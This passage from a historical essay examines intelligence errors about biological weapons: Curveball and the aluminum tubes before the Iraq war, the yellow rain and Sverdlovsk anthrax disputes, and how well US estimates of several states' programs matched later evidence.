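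The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led organization that searched for weapons after the invasion, eventually sided with the technical team, judging that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen and could not have been part of a biological weapons program. It found that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that the UN had supervised the destruction of Iraq's main remaining plant in 1996. The group found no direct evidence of military biological work after 1996, and no evidence of mobile production at any time.

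Much of the evidence against Curveball was the kind a routine background check might find. Analysts who went to Iraq in the summer and fall of 2003 interviewed the people he had named as designers of the plants, and none of them knew who he was. His former supervisors said that he had lost his job in 1995, the year in which he claimed the secret project began. He had described an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but his family said that he was abroad at the time, and by January 2004 the CIA had travel records to prove it. When the Germans let the CIA question him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agencies withdrew his reports, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

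The CIA did not welcome the correction. When one of the WINPAC analysts who had investigated in Iraq argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator, his office director accused him of "making waves" and being "biased". The analyst told the WMD Commission that WINPAC then asked him to leave. Another analyst, who wanted to publish a reassessment of Iraq's chemical program, also had to leave. Managers had some reason for caution, since other analysts still believed Curveball and the search of Iraq was not finished. But in March 2005, ten months after the CIA had withdrawn Curveball's reports, WINPAC had still not published a reassessment of the biological program.

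The commission did not think this intolerance had begun with Iraq or was limited to WINPAC. In a 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent in the CIA's analytic branch as a whole.

### The aluminum tubes

In another part of the same estimate, well-informed critics had access to the evidence, but their view did not prevail. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq already made. The Iraq Survey Group later found that rockets were the best explanation.

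The Energy Department's specialists knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government. They had clearances and samples to study, and they had been making their case in writing since April 2001. But only the State Department's intelligence bureau joined their dissent in the estimate. The CIA and DIA had the support of the agencies that intercept communications and interpret satellite images, neither of which specialized in centrifuges. A senior intelligence official complained to the WMD Commission that in such estimates the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE".

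The majority also relied on mistaken experts. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, which matched the tubes exactly. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001, but the Army analysts said they had never received them. When a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the CIA refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The CIA also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst explained to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

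The Energy Department weakened its objection by agreeing with the CIA that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. It relied on other evidence, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which were later traced to forged documents. One of its analysts later admitted that before the war the department had not wanted to deny that Iraq was rebuilding the program. The two sides therefore appeared to agree on the main conclusion, although each rejected an important part of the other's argument for it.

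Access helped in this case. The dissenters found the error and recorded it in the estimate, where a careful reader could compare the arguments, whereas readers had no such warning about Curveball. But the procedure did not give extra weight to the people who knew most about the subject. Tenet told the Senate committee that he had not known about the dispute until September 2002, more than a year after it began.

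### How much secrecy explains

Secrecy protected Curveball most at the beginning, when the Germans kept him from the Americans. They had reasons to protect him. A CIA message from January 2003 warned that his family in Iraq would be killed if his identity became known. But the same secrecy prevented the simple checks that later exposed him. Foreign services also shared reports without identifying their sources, which the WMD Commission thought was one reason so many Western governments seemed to reach the same conclusion independently.

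Even the postwar investigators depended on what officials would show them. The White House refused to give the Senate committee the president's daily intelligence briefs but let the commission read a selection of them. After the commission published its findings, the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, acknowledged that the commission had details his yearlong inquiry had missed, according to the Taipei Times (2005). A CIA spokeswoman said that the agency's new director had first learned of the matter from the commission's report.

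The commission nevertheless put most of the blame on poor collection, untested assumptions and bad management. Analysts already believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they demanded proof that it had none and dismissed contrary evidence as deception. The commission argued that better sharing alone would not have fixed this, because "most analysts were thinking the same thing". The Senate Intelligence Committee also blamed "group think", and found that nobody had used the agencies' existing procedures for challenging assumptions, such as red teams.

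UN inspectors provided a partly open check when they returned to Iraq in November 2002. They relied on governments for confidential tips, but they could visit suspected sites and reported publicly to the Security Council. They found no sign of weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had listed as a place for producing biological agents. According to a 2005 investigation by the Los Angeles Times, a team visited Curveball's supposed production site three days after Powell's speech and found the wall still standing. On March 7, 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that several inspections had found no evidence of banned mobile facilities.

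The UN's nuclear inspectors concluded that the tubes were for rockets, and they recognized the Niger documents as forgeries as soon as they received copies. One of the documents gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had been able to examine the same papers since October but had not.

American analysts discounted much of what the inspectors reported because they believed the inspectors were inexperienced and had been deceived by Iraq. A few months of inspections could not prove that Iraq had hidden nothing, and the invasion cut them short. Still, the inspectors tested claims that the agencies had treated as settled, and their findings on the mobile laboratories, the tubes and the uranium were closer to the truth than the estimate was.

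The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that better methods would have led the agencies to the right answer. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he argued that the official inquiries underrated how reasonable it was to infer that Saddam Hussein had weapons programs. Saddam had built such weapons before, had lied about them, and was obstructing inspectors even though his country suffered greatly for it. Jervis thought careful analysts would probably still have made the same inference, but with much less certainty.

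Exposing a fabricator removes the support he gave to a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose analysts put the chance of an active biological program at 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, before they heard of Curveball. If they think his reports are ten times as likely if a program exists as if none does, the odds rise to 30 to 2, or about 94 percent. If they then learn that he would have told the same story whether or not a program existed, the figure returns to 60 percent.

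The WMD Commission partly agreed with Jervis. It did not criticize the agencies for suspecting Iraq, but said they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. Such candor could have mattered, because "Iraq may have biological weapons, but our main informant is unverified" is a weaker argument for war than "Iraq has biological weapons". It would also have given officials a reason to let the UN inspectors continue. But Jervis's argument implies that opening the files to more reviewers would not have settled the question. Reviewers could have discredited Curveball in 2002, but they would have needed evidence from inside Iraq to show that it had no weapons.

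Some critics put more weight on political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate suggested, without proving, that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. The commission rejected the charge because every analyst it interviewed denied changing a judgment under pressure, and the Senate committee's 2004 report also found no evidence of such pressure. Jervis was skeptical of the charge too, partly because governments that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons. On the mobile laboratories, the timing partly supports the skeptics, because the agencies had accepted much of Curveball's story by December 2000, before Bush took office.

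The commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee later took up that question. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the committee concluded in 2008 that the intelligence of the time did not support several of the administration's claims about Iraqi weapons. The commission may also have missed relevant evidence. Peters's *Oh, that email* recounts that when a Newsweek reporter asked Silberman about the CIA official's e-mail of February 4, 2003, he replied "What email?" The commission's account of Curveball quotes the warning sent that day, but not the reply that the war would happen regardless.

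That reply is evidence that one official thought the truth about Curveball no longer mattered to the decision, but not that anyone had altered an analysis to suit the White House. The commission's evidence of political influence is stronger for the period after the invasion. WINPAC analysts told the commission that managers were slow to abandon Curveball because they worried about how doing so would look to the CIA's leadership and to "downtown", meaning the administration.

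## Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk: two secret findings tested by outside scientists

Two decades before the Iraq estimate, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. One charge concerned a yellow substance that fell on villages in Southeast Asia, and the other an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials kept much of the evidence secret, and some outside scientists doubted both charges. The scientists were almost certainly right about the yellow substance and wrong about the anthrax. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government on biological weapons since the 1960s, played a leading part in both disputes.

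### The yellow rain charge

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins to its allies for use against rebels in Laos and Cambodia, and had used them itself in Afghanistan. In two reports the next year, the State Department listed about 400 attacks in Southeast Asia since 1975. Witnesses said some of the attacks had killed hundreds of people.

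Most of the alleged attacks were on the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces in Laos. After the communists won in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese troops attacked Hmong villages, and tens of thousands of people fled to Thailand. Many refugees told interviewers that aircraft had sprayed a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit, bleed and die. Some handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. Cambodian fighters told similar stories.

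Army chemists found no known chemical weapon in the samples. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, writes that Sharon Watson, a toxicologist at a military medical intelligence center, proposed trichothecenes as the cause in July 1981 because the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by these toxins, which certain grain molds produce. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported trichothecenes in vegetation and in the blood and urine of alleged victims, and a Rutgers University chemist found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. In a February 1982 estimate, the intelligence agencies conceded that their evidence of the Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense", but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

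### From pollen to bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defense laboratory, put a yellow sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Scientists in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. When American officials announced the discovery in November, they said the weapon's makers had added pollen on purpose to help keep the toxin in the victim's body, and Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

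*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), the fullest account of what followed, was written by two of the government's main critics. It describes a workshop that Meselson and a colleague organized in April 1983 for 35 government and university experts, in fields from anthropology to analytical chemistry. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, had found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf, whereas a weapon from a Soviet factory should have been much more uniform. A State Department analyst had already remarked that bees collect this kind of pollen, but nobody at the workshop could explain how bees had produced the spots.

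As the meeting ended, a botanist suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley concluded from a description of the spots that they were bee droppings. American investigators had had such samples since 1979 without consulting anyone who recognized them.

Entomologists did not yet know whether the region's bees defecated together in flight. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched a swarm, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. A US government team saw similar showers the next month, and one fell on the team's doctor and interpreter. Akratanakul said that he had never noticed the droppings in his years of work before the controversy, so it is not surprising that villagers had not recognized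 them.

Laboratory comparisons supported Seeley's idea. The pollen grains in the ABC News sample were empty shells, like those left after a bee has digested the contents. Chinese scientists had described the same phenomenon in a 1977 article. Villagers in Jiangsu Province had called it "yellow rain", and some had thought aircraft were spraying poison. Western investigators learned of the article only in 1983.

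### Toxins that other laboratories could not find

Even if the spots were bee droppings, that did not explain the toxins. The Minnesota laboratory reported trichothecenes in a large share of its samples, but government laboratories in four countries found none in theirs.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine | In nearly 40% |
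| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, 20 biomedical | None |
| Swedish defense research institute | About 50 | None |
| French defense research center | Number not published | None |

Most of these laboratories tested different material, but the American and British government chemists examined portions of the sample that had given Minnesota its highest reading, 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2. They found no T-2, although they could have detected a few parts per million.

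Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination because the Minnesota researchers had published more than twenty papers on work with larger quantities of trichothecenes in the four years before they began looking for traces. Testing people who had never reported an attack is one way to detect contamination. An employee of the military medical intelligence center compiled the results of such tests in 1987 and listed 24 of 146 people as positive.

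Katz and Singer dispute this in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, a 2007 study that is the main later defense of the government's case. They report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that all the comparison samples were negative. If the counts of positives in both accounts are correct, the rates were nearly the same, at 18 percent among alleged victims and 16 percent among everyone else. The identical total of 146 also makes it possible that someone confused the two groups. Meselson and Robinson recommend an audit of the original laboratory records, which might settle the matter.

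Defenders reply that the government laboratories waited months before testing their samples, and the toxins could have broken down by then. Tucker cites a Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But rapid decay would make the positive results harder to explain, since Minnesota had received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack. Blood tests raise a similar problem. Army researchers who injected monkeys with T-2 concluded that a blood test would detect the poisoning only during the first six hours, and most refugees gave blood weeks after the events they described.

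Moldy food was another possible source of the trichothecenes. Canadian scientists found them in the blood of five of 270 Thais who had not reported any attack. Watson objected that the five were soldiers who ate refrigerated food, in which molds can produce T-2, so they were a poor comparison for villagers without electricity.

### The witnesses questioned again

The early interviews were biased toward confirming that attacks had occurred. In 1979 an Army medical team met only refugees whom its Hmong interpreters had selected for saying they had witnessed attacks. The second question on the team's form was "Where were you when it happened?"

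From November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments spent three years in Thailand checking such accounts. One man who had earlier described seeing six deaths "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. Members of three families who had lived ten meters apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months, although earlier interviewers had often recorded exact days. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place and had never seen evidence of one. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in seven months and found no medical confirmation of any. Some refugees, when shown leaves with bee droppings, identified the droppings as the poison.

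The team reported in 1985 that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not announce this, and the critics learned of it from telegrams they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials had also disregarded an earlier warning. In his March 1982 report to Congress, Haig cited a Laotian pilot who believed he had fired rockets containing poison. An American Air Force pilot had questioned the man and told Washington in January 1981 that this was very unlikely.

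### Why the charge still stands

The United States repeated the accusation in a series of reports on Soviet treaty violations (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987). It has not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia, but at his 1991 Senate hearing to become director of the CIA, Robert Gates admitted that the agency's allegation of chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false.

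Officials said they had compelling secret evidence for the rest but refused to release it. Watson and two other analysts were still defending their conclusion when Tucker wrote. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that governments must act on the best intelligence available, and that waiting for scientific proof would have endangered thousands of people. This argument is a reasonable defense of raising the alarm in 1981, but not of standing by the accusation after the government's own investigators had failed to confirm it.

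Katz and Singer, who had access to 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents, make a stronger case. They found that refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 percent of the time. A quarter of the alleged attacks did not come from the air, and 69 were in Afghanistan, where nobody has observed such showers of bee droppings. Some of the environmental samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen, and bee droppings can't explain why people died.

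The two researchers divided the evidence into 12 blocks, rated the reliability of each, and scored how well it supported three hypotheses on a scale from 0 to 10. Deliberate attack averaged 7.6, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They concluded that someone had used chemical or toxin weapons, but could not say which ones or who was responsible.

Katz and Singer's scoring favors that result by treating natural causes and mistaken stories as rival explanations, whereas the critics combine them. In the critics' account, frightened people suffering from disease, explosions, smoke and perhaps tear gas blamed the yellow spots, and then rumor and leading questions spread the story. People living through real bombardment would also report poison at the times and places of real military activity, so the 60 percent match does little to distinguish the two explanations. Katz was a consultant to the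 State Department's biological weapons office. Katz and Singer acknowledge that bias could have affected their ratings, and they offered readers the documents so that others could make their own ratings.

No one can rule out that at least one of the hundreds of incidents involved a chemical weapon. But no one, including the Hmong, who collected many samples of the yellow substance, ever turned in a rocket or shell with toxin on it. A retired CIA officer wrote that hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners had told him and his colleagues nothing to support the charge.

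### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, while the first yellow rain reports were reaching Washington, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million with a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Early in 1980 a Russian émigré magazine reported that an explosion at a military site had released a cloud of anthrax and killed about a thousand people. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring and found possible support for the story.

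US intelligence correctly concluded that the military facility was responsible. One memorandum, quoted by the document publisher Paperless Archives, called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling", partly because Soviet soldiers had supposedly carried out almost the whole response. But later investigators found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical and public health work.

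The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. This was plausible, since anthrax had occurred among the region's livestock for decades. The CIA brought Meselson into a small working group on the outbreak in 1980, and he thought the Soviet explanation might be true. As he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, the timing seemed to count against a cloud of anthrax. According to textbooks, people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about a week, but new cases had appeared for some six weeks, which bad meat kept in refrigerators could explain more easily than a passing cloud. He also noticed that four villages with sick livestock lay in a straight line, but thought a highway might account for it.

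The textbooks were wrong about the timing. Published experiments on monkeys from the 1950s and 1960s had already shown that inhaled spores can stay alive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. A reader who knew this research could have answered Meselson's main objection in 1980, so secrecy was not the only obstacle.

In 1986 Soviet officials let Meselson meet four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 three Soviet physicians gave lectures in the United States. They reported 96 cases. Of the 79 patients with intestinal infections, 64 died. The other 17 patients had skin infections and survived. The doctors showed photographs of damaged intestines, which seemed to support the Soviet explanation that meat had caused the outbreak. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called their account "plausible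 and consistent with what is known" from earlier outbreaks, and announced plans for further study. An editorial in the same issue declared the American accounts of both yellow rain and Sverdlovsk wrong.

Meselson told Statecraft that readers had mistaken his summary of the Soviet account for his own belief. He had not called the account proven, but he had himself judged it "plausible," and that judgment was too generous to witnesses whom the Soviet government had selected.

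Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, says in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues recognized the meat story as "utter nonsense". The pattern and timing of the cases pointed to a single airborne release. Romanenko and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB agents took the medical records from his office.

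### The map and the wind

The collapse of the Soviet Union opened Sverdlovsk to outsiders. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak, but he gave no details. Meselson arrived the next month with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who was his wife, and a Russian doctor who had treated the patients. They returned in August 1993.

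Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They started with a list of the names and addresses of 68 dead, which the Russian government had taken from KGB records to compensate the families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to learn where each patient had been before falling ill.

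The investigators knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked. They mapped most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners and people on vacation at home. This placed 57 patients in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived inside the strip, which brought the total to 60.

Counting patients who either lived or worked in the strip made a match somewhat easier, but 57 matches is still far more than chance would produce. If 30,000 people, or 2.5 percent of the city's population, spent their days there, only one or two of the 66 patients would have been in the strip by chance.

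A cluster in one part of the city would not rule out meat as the source, because a market may serve a single neighborhood. The investigators therefore needed to know when the patients had been exposed. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19, beginning on Monday, April 2. The first recorded patient fell ill on April 4. If one release infected everyone, it must have happened between those dates.

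Weather records from the city's airport narrowed this to Monday, April 2, when the wind blew from the north along the strip from early morning until evening. It did not do so again before the first patient became ill, and winds from that direction made up fewer than 2 percent of the reports for the rest of April. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound. Sales of bad meat would not explain why the cases lined up with that day's wind.

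Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on April 2. The map could not show what the staff had been doing there. Military officials said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no leak. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the large, secret Soviet weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. The investigators also could not explain why they found no victim younger than 24.

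### Who held the evidence

Meselson wanted independent evidence in both disputes, but he could get it much sooner for yellow rain. Refugees gave the spots to officials and journalists from several countries. Scientists could divide a sample, examine it under a microscope and compare it with fresh bee droppings without Moscow's permission. The evidence from Sverdlovsk was patients' addresses, medical records and autopsy results, most of which the Soviet state controlled. More than 200 scientists and arms control specialists attended the 1988 lectures, but without the data, each had little chance of finding the error.

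American secrecy also made that mistake more likely. The US government kept most of its evidence on Sverdlovsk classified, so outsiders could not weigh it properly against the Soviet account. Its accusation was accurate, but they also had good reason to distrust it, because officials were still defending the discredited yellow rain charge.

Government scientists also helped correct the yellow rain finding. A British government scientist found the pollen, Army chemists failed to find the toxins, and a US government team showed that the interviews were unreliable. But the US government had not thought to ask a bee specialist, and it did not publish its own team's doubts.

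Preserving the evidence mattered as well as sharing it. According to Katz and Singer, the samples from the yellow rain investigation no longer exist, so nobody can retest them with better instruments. Autopsy specimens from Sverdlovsk survived, and a pathologist's re-examination years later led the investigators to remove three people from the list of anthrax deaths.

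## How accurate estimates of state biological weapons programs proved to be

The United States was right that the anthrax in Sverdlovsk came from a military facility, but knew little about the program behind it. Western governments learned how large that program was only after two of its senior scientists left the country. Several other governments have since given up biological weapons programs or turned out to have none, so intelligence agencies' estimates can be checked against what was there.

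### What it takes to score an estimate

A reviewer who wants to score an old estimate has to establish what the analysts claimed, how confident they were, and what was true.

The claim that a state has a biological weapons program can mean different things. The US State Department (2025) defines a biological warfare program as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, produce or keep agents for use as weapons. A military laboratory that studied toxins on its own initiative would not qualify, though many readers would probably count it. Analysts can also be right that a program exists and badly wrong about its size.

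Analysts' confidence is even harder to check, because they have usually expressed it in words. In 1951 American agencies wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board responsible for the estimate what probability they had meant. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) recount in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the colleagues' answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

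The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The Soviet Union did not invade Yugoslavia, so the 1951 estimate scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it meant a 20 percent chance of invasion, as one colleague read it, and 0.8² = 0.64 if it meant 80 percent, as another did.

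No single source is enough to show how accurate an estimate was. Insiders can lie, as Curveball did. Inspectors see only what remains, and governments confess selectively and can later retract what they admitted. President Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program, but Russia now officially denies that it did.

### Programs that nobody can score

If a program stays hidden, the record omits both the program and the analysts' failure to detect it. False accusations also tend to survive, because they are hard to disprove. One authentic document can prove that a program existed, but proving that Iraq had none took an invasion and a search by more than a thousand people.

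In a hypothetical case, agencies accuse ten countries, five of which have programs. Defectors expose three of the five real programs, but only one of the five innocent countries undergoes a search thorough enough to clear it. The public then knows the truth about four accusations, three of them correct, and may credit the agencies with 75 percent accuracy when the true figure is 50 percent. If two more countries have programs that nobody suspects, those misses do not appear in the record.

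Some accusations have remained unresolved for decades. The United States alleged that Egypt had a biological weapons stockpile by 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. In 2015, the United States said the available information did not indicate any banned activity there, but this did not establish whether the stockpile had ever existed.

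The programs that became public are also an unusual sample, because most belonged to governments that collapsed, lost a war, handed over power or made a deal. Agencies' estimates may have been better or worse for stable governments that keep outsiders out of their laboratories.

### The record

| Program | What US analysts believed | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, to 1989 | An illegal program, mainly at military sites | Defectors, site visits and a Russian admission revealed a much larger one, partly under civilian cover | Underestimate |
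| Iraq, before 1991 | A program, but its main factory was unknown | UN inspections and Iraqi documents revealed the factory and filled weapons | Underestimate |
| South Africa, 1980s | Little of the analysis is public | Testimony and documents confirmed a small program | Unresolved |
| Libya, 1990s to 2003 | At least small-scale research | Inspectors found only sites with civilian uses; officials gave partial accounts | Unresolved, possibly an overestimate |
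| Cuba, 1999 to 2004 | At least a limited research effort | No inspection; the agencies themselves became unsure | Unresolved, probably an overestimate |
| Iraq, 2002 | An active program with weapons | A postwar search found neither | Overestimate |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, to 2001 | Crude training and perhaps a small quantity of one agent | Captured documents and sites revealed an organized program | Underestimate of the effort; its achievements are disputed |

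The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat soon after it signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Biopreparat was nominally a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, but its institutes secretly developed weapons for the military. By 1984 the United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, so intelligence agencies were right that a program existed. They did not grasp its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, followed him to the West in 1992 and described a program with tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites.

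Other evidence supported the two men. In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that did not fit the civilian explanation, although their hosts, including Alibekov, obstructed the visit. Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992. Some of Alibekov's claims about particular weapons remain uncorroborated, but few specialists outside Russia doubt the scale of the program. Satellites had done little to help find it. In its study of Libya, the WMD Commission observed that biological facilities have few distinguishing features in images and that much of their equipment has civilian uses.

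Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. By Alibekov's account, he and his colleagues assumed that the Americans had secretly continued their own program after President Nixon ended it in 1969. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of an active program.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts correctly believed that Iraq was working on biological weapons, but they did not know about its main production plant, Al Hakam, and coalition aircraft did not bomb it. UN inspectors later found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in August, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads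 with them. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. American officials who cited him before the 2003 invasion tended to mention only Iraq's concealment, but the search after the invasion confirmed his account of the destruction for biological weapons.

UN inspectors may have assessed Iraq's weapons more accurately than American analysts did. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the council that produces National Intelligence Estimates, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that the UN inspection body, UNSCOM, came to know more about Iraq than any single government did. In the mid- to late 1990s, UNSCOM began to doubt that large stocks remained. American analysts had little new evidence of their own but discounted those doubts, as they later discounted the findings of the 2002 inspections.

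Unusually, more is known about South Africa's program than about other governments' estimates of it. The South African military ran a secret chemical and biological program, Project Coast, from 1981 until the early 1990s, partly through front companies. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission examined it in public hearings in 1998. American and British diplomats had protested about the program in 1994, so their governments knew something by then, but too little of their earlier analysis is public to judge its accuracy.

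Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons in December 2003 and admitted inspectors, which seemed to offer an ideal test of earlier intelligence estimates. US intelligence had been largely right about Libya's nuclear purchases, mainly because it had penetrated the smuggling network that supplied the country. Most analysts had also judged for years that Libya was pursuing at least small-scale research on biological weapons. From the late 1990s they saw signs of a revival, including purchases of equipment with both civilian and military uses.

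The inspectors could not confirm any of this. Every suspect site they visited had a legitimate civilian use. One Libyan official said that the program had never gone beyond planning and that Muammar Qaddafi had ended it before 1993 because he thought it too dangerous. A senior official refused to discuss the program's purpose, and lower-ranking ones denied working on weapons. The commission concluded that it could not measure the accuracy of the estimate, but said that Libya might have had no active program. It also found that analysts had often treated buying equipment as proof of being able to use it. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that a commission spokesman acknowledged a "discrepancy" between Libya's account and earlier US judgments, but said that the specifics were classified.

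The argument over Cuba was mostly inside the US government. In May 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said in a speech that Cuba had "at least a limited" offensive research effort and had supplied useful technology to other hostile states. Months earlier, a biological weapons analyst in the department's intelligence bureau had objected to stronger wording in a draft. Bolton rebuked him and tried to have him moved to other work. Senators learned of this in 2005, when they considered Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations. The intelligence agencies had approved the speech's final wording, which matched their 1999 assessment, so the dispute was about how far an official could go beyond that assessment.

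After the intelligence failure in Iraq, the agencies reviewed the evidence on Cuba under stricter standards, and in 2004 they said it was no longer clear that Cuba had an active program. The State Department still listed Cuba among six countries of biological concern in its 2005 compliance report, according to the Arms Control Association. Nobody has inspected Cuba's laboratories to settle the matter. The reason to think the original estimate was too high is that the agencies lost confidence in it without any change in Cuba to explain why.

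Shortly before US forces searched al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, the agencies thought the group had "probably" acquired a small quantity of a dangerous organism that the WMD Commission calls only "Agent X". The forces found documents and evidence of several sites, which pointed to an organized program two years old. An official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center said that the agencies had "entirely missed" the program's scope, and might still not have known of it without a few captured papers. In 2000, some specialists in state programs had thought that terrorism analysts were exaggerating the danger, because Afghanistan lacked the necessary resources. The two groups seldom worked together, and the commission thought their rivalry was useless without a serious exchange of views.

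How much al-Qaeda achieved is less certain. The commission mentioned reports that al-Qaeda had isolated Agent X but questioned their reliability. Kathleen Vogel, relying on declassified government reports, wrote that the group had failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and that one makeshift laboratory showed no sign of technical work. Because the commission redacted the agent's name, readers can't be sure the two accounts concern the same organism.

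### Whether the errors lean one way

The cases suggest that the agencies' errors changed direction over time. The agencies underestimated the Soviet and Iraqi programs before 1991, then overestimated Iraq's in 2002 and probably Cuba's and Libya's around the same time.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) explain that when politicians berate analysts for a mistake, the easiest response is to avoid repeating it. An analyst who missed a weapons program may then report one on weaker evidence. That analyst will catch more real programs but also accuse more innocent countries, without getting any better at telling which countries have programs. The Iraq analysts did remember having underestimated Saddam before 1991, and the reassessment of Cuba followed the embarrassment over Iraq. Mandel and Tetlock worry that training can have the same effect, since analysts warned only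 about overconfidence may become underconfident.

The evidence for a swing is weak, however. If each error were equally likely to go either way, there would be a one in 16 chance that, across the five state cases, both early errors would go in one direction and all three later ones in the other. Excluding the doubtful verdicts on Libya and Cuba raises the chance to one in four. The cases are also not independent, since many of the same people worked on them. And in the early 1980s the United States was overestimating and underestimating the same adversary at once, because it was making the yellow rain charge while still missing most of Biopreparat.

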